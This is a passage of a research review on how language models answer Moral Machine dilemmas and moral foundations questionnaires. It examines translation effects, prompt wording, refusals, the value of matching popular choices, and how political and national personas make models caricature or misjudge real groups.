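Even a clear mapping would be limited because the translation tool has only one version of English for the United States, Britain and Nigeria, and one of Spanish for Spain and Mexico. The model therefore gives a single set of answers for countries whose people may choose differently. Translation errors could also have affected the scores. Human raters judged most of the translations they checked to be good, but the only rater for Polish gave those translations an average of 2.26 out of 5.

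The groups of languages in which Llama 3.1 70B made similar choices don't match the human clusters either. In one group, which included Dutch, Tamil, Yoruba and Georgian, the model gave more weight to animals' lives than it did in other languages. English was in a group with Arabic, Chinese and Finnish.

In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) looked directly for the three human clusters in models' choices. They used the Moral Machine website's ten languages and its translations of the dilemmas, which removes one source of error. They assigned each language to the cluster containing most of the countries where it is official. No model reproduced the three clusters, but the test of the Southern cluster was weak because Spanish was the only language assigned to it, and Spanish is also the language of Spain.

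### The wording of the task

Vida and colleagues also got results that contradict the other studies. GPT-3.5 preferred saving fewer people in their study, but more people in Takemoto's. They suspect that the prompts caused the difference. Takemoto asked which case was better for autonomous driving, which may have led the model to look for the morally better outcome. Vida and colleagues told the model that it was a self-driving car and had to choose between two scenarios, but not what to aim for. They did not test this explanation, and the two studies may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5.

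The contrast is even greater for Llama 3 70B. In Jin and colleagues' test it saved humans over pets 94% of the time and larger groups 83% of the time, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto found it among the models closest to people. In Vida and colleagues' test it preferred pets to humans, smaller groups to larger ones and people of low status to people of high status. The model could have misunderstood the answer format, thinking the number it gave stood for the group to save rather than the outcome to bring about, which would make its preferences appear reversed. That wouldn't explain the results for GPT-3.5, which favoured smaller groups but also, as people do, favoured the law-abiding.

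Smaller changes in wording matter less. Jin and colleagues rephrased the opening sentence of the dilemmas in five ways for two Llama models, and in 76% of cases at least four of the five versions led to the same choice. The studies therefore probably conflict because they defined the task differently or used different model versions, not because of small differences in phrasing.

In Vida and colleagues' study, none of the models they analysed matched people's choices well. Gemini 1.0 Pro came closest, with an average error of 0.30 per attribute. That was only slightly better than three other models, which chose more or less at random and had average errors of 0.32 to 0.34.

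Refusals add to the uncertainty. Llama 2 gave clear answers to 80% of Takemoto's dilemmas but refused to answer any of those used by Vida and colleagues. In that study, 38% of sessions in Arabic were unusable across all models, compared with 1% in English. Jin and colleagues found that models usually chose between humans and pets but avoided choosing by gender. AMCEs, like the questionnaire scores, exclude such refusals.

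### Should models match popular choices?

The Moral Machine is a doubtful standard for moral judgment, though several of these studies treat a model's closeness to people's choices as a sign that the model judges well. Its dilemmas offer two options and no way to abstain, and Takemoto notes that many people choose a neutral option when similar dilemmas include one. The dilemmas also specify exactly who each person is and who will die, which no real car would be able to determine for certain.

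Popular choices can also conflict with carefully considered rules. Awad and colleagues compare their results with the ethics code that a German government commission on automated driving published in 2017. The code puts human life above animal life, as most people do. But it prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, while the preference for the young is one of the three strongest in the human data. A model that followed this rule would have an AMCE of 0 for age, gender, fitness and status. Even if it matched people on everything else, it would be about 0.6 away from them, the same distance as the closest model in the 52-model study. GPT-4o's weak preference for the young therefore counts against it when models are scored by their distance from people, even though it is closer to the German code than people's stronger preference is.

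Awad and colleagues argued that policymakers should know what the public thinks, partly because policymakers would have to explain a decision to give children no special protection. The researchers did not propose that cars should follow the majority.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar make a more general objection in *Beyond Verdicts*. Of the 69 papers they reviewed that evaluate the moral competence of language models, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, often the opinions of crowd-workers. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so there is usually no single correct answer to match. Combining many people's judgments doesn't solve this, because different methods give different results, and the combined judgments can be inconsistent even if each person's are consistent.

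They also object that a Moral Machine dilemma lists exactly the facts that are supposed to matter, whereas an adviser or an autonomous agent has to notice them among many irrelevant ones. A verdict that matches people's can also rest on bad reasons, as PaLM 2's false explanations illustrate.

Researchers can still use the Moral Machine to describe whose choices a model's choices resemble, but a model closer to human choices is not automatically better. Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model's verdicts are within the range of reasonable disagreement, whether it can justify them, whether it judges similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are understandable. By the consistency criterion, a model that saves the larger group under one prompt and the smaller group under another has a more serious problem than one that is consistently some distance from the world average.

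## Can a model speak for a group it is told to represent?

A model can speak for a group only roughly. When researchers tell a model to answer as a member of a group, its answers usually move in the expected direction. But they can move too far, and sometimes end up further from the real group's answers than the model's default answers were. Models also make systematic errors when they estimate the moral views of other countries.

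### Political labels and moral vocabulary

An early study, *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022), tested whether a political label changes the moral vocabulary of a model's arguments. Each prompt combined a short scenario, a political identity and a verdict. For example, a prompt might describe someone's conduct and ask for a liberal's moral arguments that the conduct was wrong. Simmons combined 3,000 scenarios with two identities ("liberal" and "conservative") and two verdicts, making 12,000 prompts. Four models wrote about 50 words for each prompt: OPT-30B, an open model from Meta, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models.

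To measure the vocabulary, Simmons used three dictionaries that link words to the five foundations. The smallest has 324 word stems and the largest 3,270 words. A foundation's score is its share of all the foundation words in a text:

share of *f* = words for *f* / words for all five foundations

Suppose a "liberal" text contains three care words and one authority word, and a "conservative" text contains one care word and three authority words. The share of care words is 0.75 in the first and 0.25 in the second, a difference of 0.50. For authority words, the difference is −0.50. The real differences could be much smaller. When words were counted with one dictionary, the liberal label lowered the share of purity words by only one or two percentage points.

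Comparing the liberal and conservative labels across four models, five foundations and three dictionaries gave 60 average differences. Of these, 49 matched the pattern found among American liberals and conservatives, with more care and fairness words under the liberal label and more binding words under the conservative one. The 11 exceptions were all smaller than one percentage point. The 60 results are not independent, though, because the three dictionaries scored the same texts.

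The results for care and authority were the most reliable, with the same direction for every dictionary and all five phrasings of the prompt. The loyalty results depended on the dictionary. With one dictionary, Simmons found more loyalty words under the liberal label for every phrasing.

Counting words shows which subjects a text mentions, but not the position taken on them. Simmons combined the words for virtues and vices, so an argument for obeying authority can score the same as an argument against it. The prompts also fixed the verdict in advance, so the study tested how a "conservative" model defends a verdict it is given, but not whether it would reach the same verdicts as conservatives.

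Simmons also examined whether larger models were better mimics. Each model's score was the sum of its differences in the expected direction, which would be 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 in the example above. The correlation between this score and model size was 0.69 for five OPT models and 0.23 for four GPT-3 models. When Simmons added two GPT-3.5 models to the GPT-3 group, that group's correlation rose to 0.84.

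That last figure mixes the effects of size and training. The two GPT-3.5 models have 175 billion parameters, the same as the largest GPT-3 model, so size can't explain why they scored higher than it did. OpenAI had trained them on code as well as text, and had tuned at least one of them with human preferences. The OPT models had no such tuning, so 0.69 is a better estimate of the effect of size, but five models are too few to establish a trend. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean better imitation, because the score keeps rising as the gap between the two texts widens, even beyond the gap between real liberals and conservatives.

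In a separate test on 170 everyday situations, Simmons compared the vocabulary of one GPT-3.5 model with that of people who wrote moral rules for the same situations. The model's vocabulary generally differed from the human average more than individual people's did. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because each person's own text is part of the average.

### Comparisons with real liberals and conservatives

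Simmons's main test only measures whether the "liberal" and "conservative" texts differ in the right direction, so a caricature of a conservative could pass it. Abdulhai and colleagues made a stricter comparison using DaVinci2, one of the models in Simmons's study. They put a sentence such as "You are politically conservative" before the MFQ and measured how far the model's scores were from those of real political groups. The table shows the model's distance from conservatives in each of their three samples, as a sum of absolute differences.

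| Prompt | Anonymous conservatives | American conservatives | Korean conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity | 1.230 | 2.567 | 2.567 |
| "Conservative" | 2.437 | 2.900 | 2.967 |
| "Moderate" | 1.770 | 2.233 | 1.033 |

In all three samples, the "conservative" model was further from real conservatives than either the default or the "moderate" model was. The label did have an effect in the right direction, since the "conservative" model was still closer to conservatives than to moderates or liberals, but the model overshot by giving too little weight to fairness, which real conservatives care about a good deal. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 learned a caricature of conservatism from its training data. People exaggerate in a similar way when they answer as a typical liberal or conservative, so a model trained on what people write about each other might well do the same.

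The liberal prompt worked better, reducing DaVinci2's distance from American liberals from 4.833 to 2.600 and from Korean liberals from 3.533 to 1.633. This may be because the model's default answers were already close to those of conservatives and far from those of liberals, which left more room to improve on the liberal side. Even with the liberal prompt, the model was closer to moderates than to liberals in both the anonymous and the American samples. The other four models in the study did not adapt to political prompts as well as DaVinci2 did.

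The team also looked for prompts that would raise one foundation above the rest, but found none that raised fairness without also raising care. Simple instructions may therefore be too imprecise to reproduce the profile of a group that combines the foundations in an unusual way.

### The donation test

Abdulhai and colleagues then tested whether these prompts affected donations as well as questionnaire answers. DaVinci2 talked with a fundraiser for the charity Save the Children. If it agreed to donate, it could choose $10, $20, $50, $100 or $250. The table shows the average amount for some of the prompts, with the spread the paper reports.

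| Prompt | Average donation | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| No identity | $92.66 | ± 15.17 |
| "You are politically liberal." | $95.86 | ± 7.61 |
| "You are politically moderate." | $79.36 | ± 10.43 |
| "You are politically conservative." | $23.93 | ± 50.81 |
| "You do not like to cause harm." | $88.09 | ± 34.64 |
| "You believe in traditional roles." | $97.71 | ± 35.91 |
| "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." | $144.87 | ± 6.35 |

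The average donation under the "conservative" prompt is low mostly because the model declined to donate in seven out of ten runs. If those runs counted as zero, the others averaged about $80, the same as under the moderate prompt. This also explains why the spread is twice the average. The number of runs is uncertain because the paper gives 20 per prompt in its method but reports the refusals out of ten.

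The refusals don't match the behavior of American conservatives, who gave more to charity than liberals did in a meta-analysis the paper cites. The moral foundations don't explain the refusals either. Conservatives endorse authority and loyalty more than liberals do, but the prompts that raised those two foundations most, about traditional roles and sacrifice for one's country, led to larger donations than the default. The word "conservative" seems to have triggered a stereotype of a person who doesn't give to charity, separate from any set of moral concerns.

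### Personas in the Moral Machine

Newer models also exaggerate political differences when they choose whom a self-driving car should spare. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave 10,000 dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They assigned the models 14 personas in seven opposing pairs, such as old and young, Western and Eastern, and conservative and progressive. For each pair, they calculated the Euclidean distance between the two personas' AMCEs, which measure how much each attribute affects the chance of being spared, and did the same for the matching groups of people.

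Among people, the widest gaps were between age groups and between men and women, while conservatives and progressives made almost the same choices. GPT-4o's choices varied most with politics, and its two political personas were 0.48 apart. They differed especially on social status, where the conservative persona favoured people of high status and the progressive persona favoured people of low status. None of the human groups reversed any of the nine average preferences, so real progressives do not favour people of low status as GPT-4o's progressive persona did.

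GPT-4o's progressive persona was the least accurate of its 14 personas, at a distance of 1.16 from human progressives. Without a persona, the model's distance from people overall was 0.85. Some personas did better than that, such as the older (0.71) and Eastern (0.72) ones, but eight of the 14 were further from their human group than the model without a persona was from people overall.

GPT-3.5 seems more successful, since 13 of its 14 personas were closer to their human group than its default answers were to people overall. The 13 included both "old" and "young", and both "Western" and "Eastern". Because the human groups differ so little from one another, the most likely explanation is that having any persona changed how the model approached the dilemmas. Kim and colleagues compared the default answers only with people overall, so their results can't separate this effect from real imitation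 of a group.

Llama 2 mostly stopped making clear choices when given some personas. It made one in 93% of dilemmas without a persona, but in only 7% as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person. Its distances for those groups are therefore based on a small and possibly unusual set of dilemmas. The study also used only one wording for the persona instruction, although earlier Moral Machine results changed considerably with the wording of the task.

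### National personas

Personas based on nationality have mixed results. Münker had six open models (a small and a large version each of Llama, Mistral and Qwen) answer the MFQ-2 as people from 19 countries, and compared their answers with those of real respondents. Münker concludes that models flatten moral differences between cultures and represent Western countries better than others, but the study's tables support only part of this conclusion.

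Across the six models, the African countries fit slightly better on average than the European ones (mean distance 1.42 versus 1.57). South Africa had the best fit of all 19 countries (1.24), and Ireland (1.96) fit worse than Nigeria (1.32) or Egypt (1.54). Japan had by far the worst fit (2.97). The paper reports these figures as mean absolute differences, but some exceed 4, the largest possible difference on a 1-to-5 scale. They are probably sums of some kind, so they are safer for ranking countries than for judging the size of the errors.

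Much of this ranking may reflect how high a model's ratings are overall. Japanese respondents had unusually low averages, and Egyptians had the highest purity score. The large Llama model was furthest from Japan (4.34) and close to Egypt (1.26), as we would expect if it gave high ratings whatever the persona. The small Mistral model was closest to Japan (1.71) and furthest from Egypt (4.79), as we would expect if its ratings were always low. If so, a good fit for Egypt doesn't show that a model has learned anything about Egyptian morality.

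Münker also tested whether the country named in the prompt made a statistically significant difference to a model's answers on each of the 36 items. For the small Mistral model, it did so on only two items, so the model's 19 "nationalities" gave essentially the same answers. For the large Mistral model and both Qwen models, it did so on at least 32, contrary to the study's general conclusion that personas are often statistically indistinguishable. But a statistically significant difference can be tiny if a model's answers hardly vary between repetitions, and it can move the answers away from those of the real population. In Haslett and colleagues' study, a matching Chinese or American persona brought answers only slightly closer to those of the corresponding population.

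Larger models were not reliably closer to people. The large Mistral model was much closer than the small one (1.04 compared with 3.49), but the small versions of Qwen and Llama were closer than the large ones.

Tuned models may also hardly vary their answers, even without a persona, which makes it harder to use them as stand-ins for survey respondents. Abdulhai and colleagues report that, on the first ten MFQ questions, the GPT-3 model DaVinci2 varied its answers to all ten, while DaVinci3, a GPT-3 model with more preference tuning, gave the same answer every time to five.

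### Estimates of national averages

A model that can't role-play an Egyptian convincingly might still estimate accurately what Egyptians believe on average. Zewail and colleagues tested this in a March 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate each MFQ-2 statement, rather than asking for the models' own answers or for role-play. They asked each question ten times and compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's age and sex distribution.

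According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the models overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in many other countries, such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Estimates for care and authority tended to be too high in Western nations, while estimates for equality and purity were too low in most nations, particularly less Western ones. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. In an earlier version of the paper, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, care was the most overestimated value and purity the most underestimated.

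Llama and Gemini models were also inaccurate, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI's models. To test whether using English caused the errors, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and questioned the models in the local languages, such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

The researchers also used a different theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, which divides morality into seven types of cooperation, including family values, reciprocity and bravery. With data from 63 countries in 29 languages, they again found large errors for non-Western populations, so the result doesn't depend on the six foundations or the particular statements in the MFQ-2.

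Part of the error might still come from national differences in how people use rating scales. These differences would affect "overall moral concern" the most, since it depends on the level of all the ratings. They are less likely to explain errors that differ between foundations, such as overestimating care while underestimating purity. But purity scores are the least comparable between countries, so the size of the purity error is uncertain.

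The main survey took place online, so its human respondents may be more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than others in their countries. If that makes their views more Western, the models' errors for the whole population could be larger than the study suggests.

Münker's results for Africa seem to contradict these, but the two studies set different tasks and used different models. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail concludes that social scientists should not replace human participants with models. The difference in tasks is one reason to be careful with that conclusion. Zewail's study gives good reason to distrust these models' estimates of non-Western averages, but simulated participants may not fail in the same way, though the persona studies give little reason to expect better.

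Mohammad Atari, one of the paper's authors, told Dolan that the errors probably reflect both the training data and the tuning that makes chatbots polite, which often relies on Western raters. He also suggested that estimates may be better for countries with more press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. The study provides no direct experimental support for either explanation.

*GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (2024) compared GPT-4's estimates of moral opinion with World Values Survey data from 63 countries. The estimates correlated with the real opinions, more closely in rich countries than in poor ones. But the real opinions varied along two main dimensions, while GPT-4's estimates varied almost entirely along one. GPT-4's ratings of how liberal or conservative each country was matched its moral estimates almost perfectly.

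A model that places every country on a single scale from liberal to conservative can be right about many of them, but it will misjudge countries that don't fit the scale, such as one that is strict about divorce but lenient about bribery. GPT-4o's political personas in the Moral Machine may have a similar fault, since the model made them differ by politics on choices where real conservatives and progressives mostly agree.
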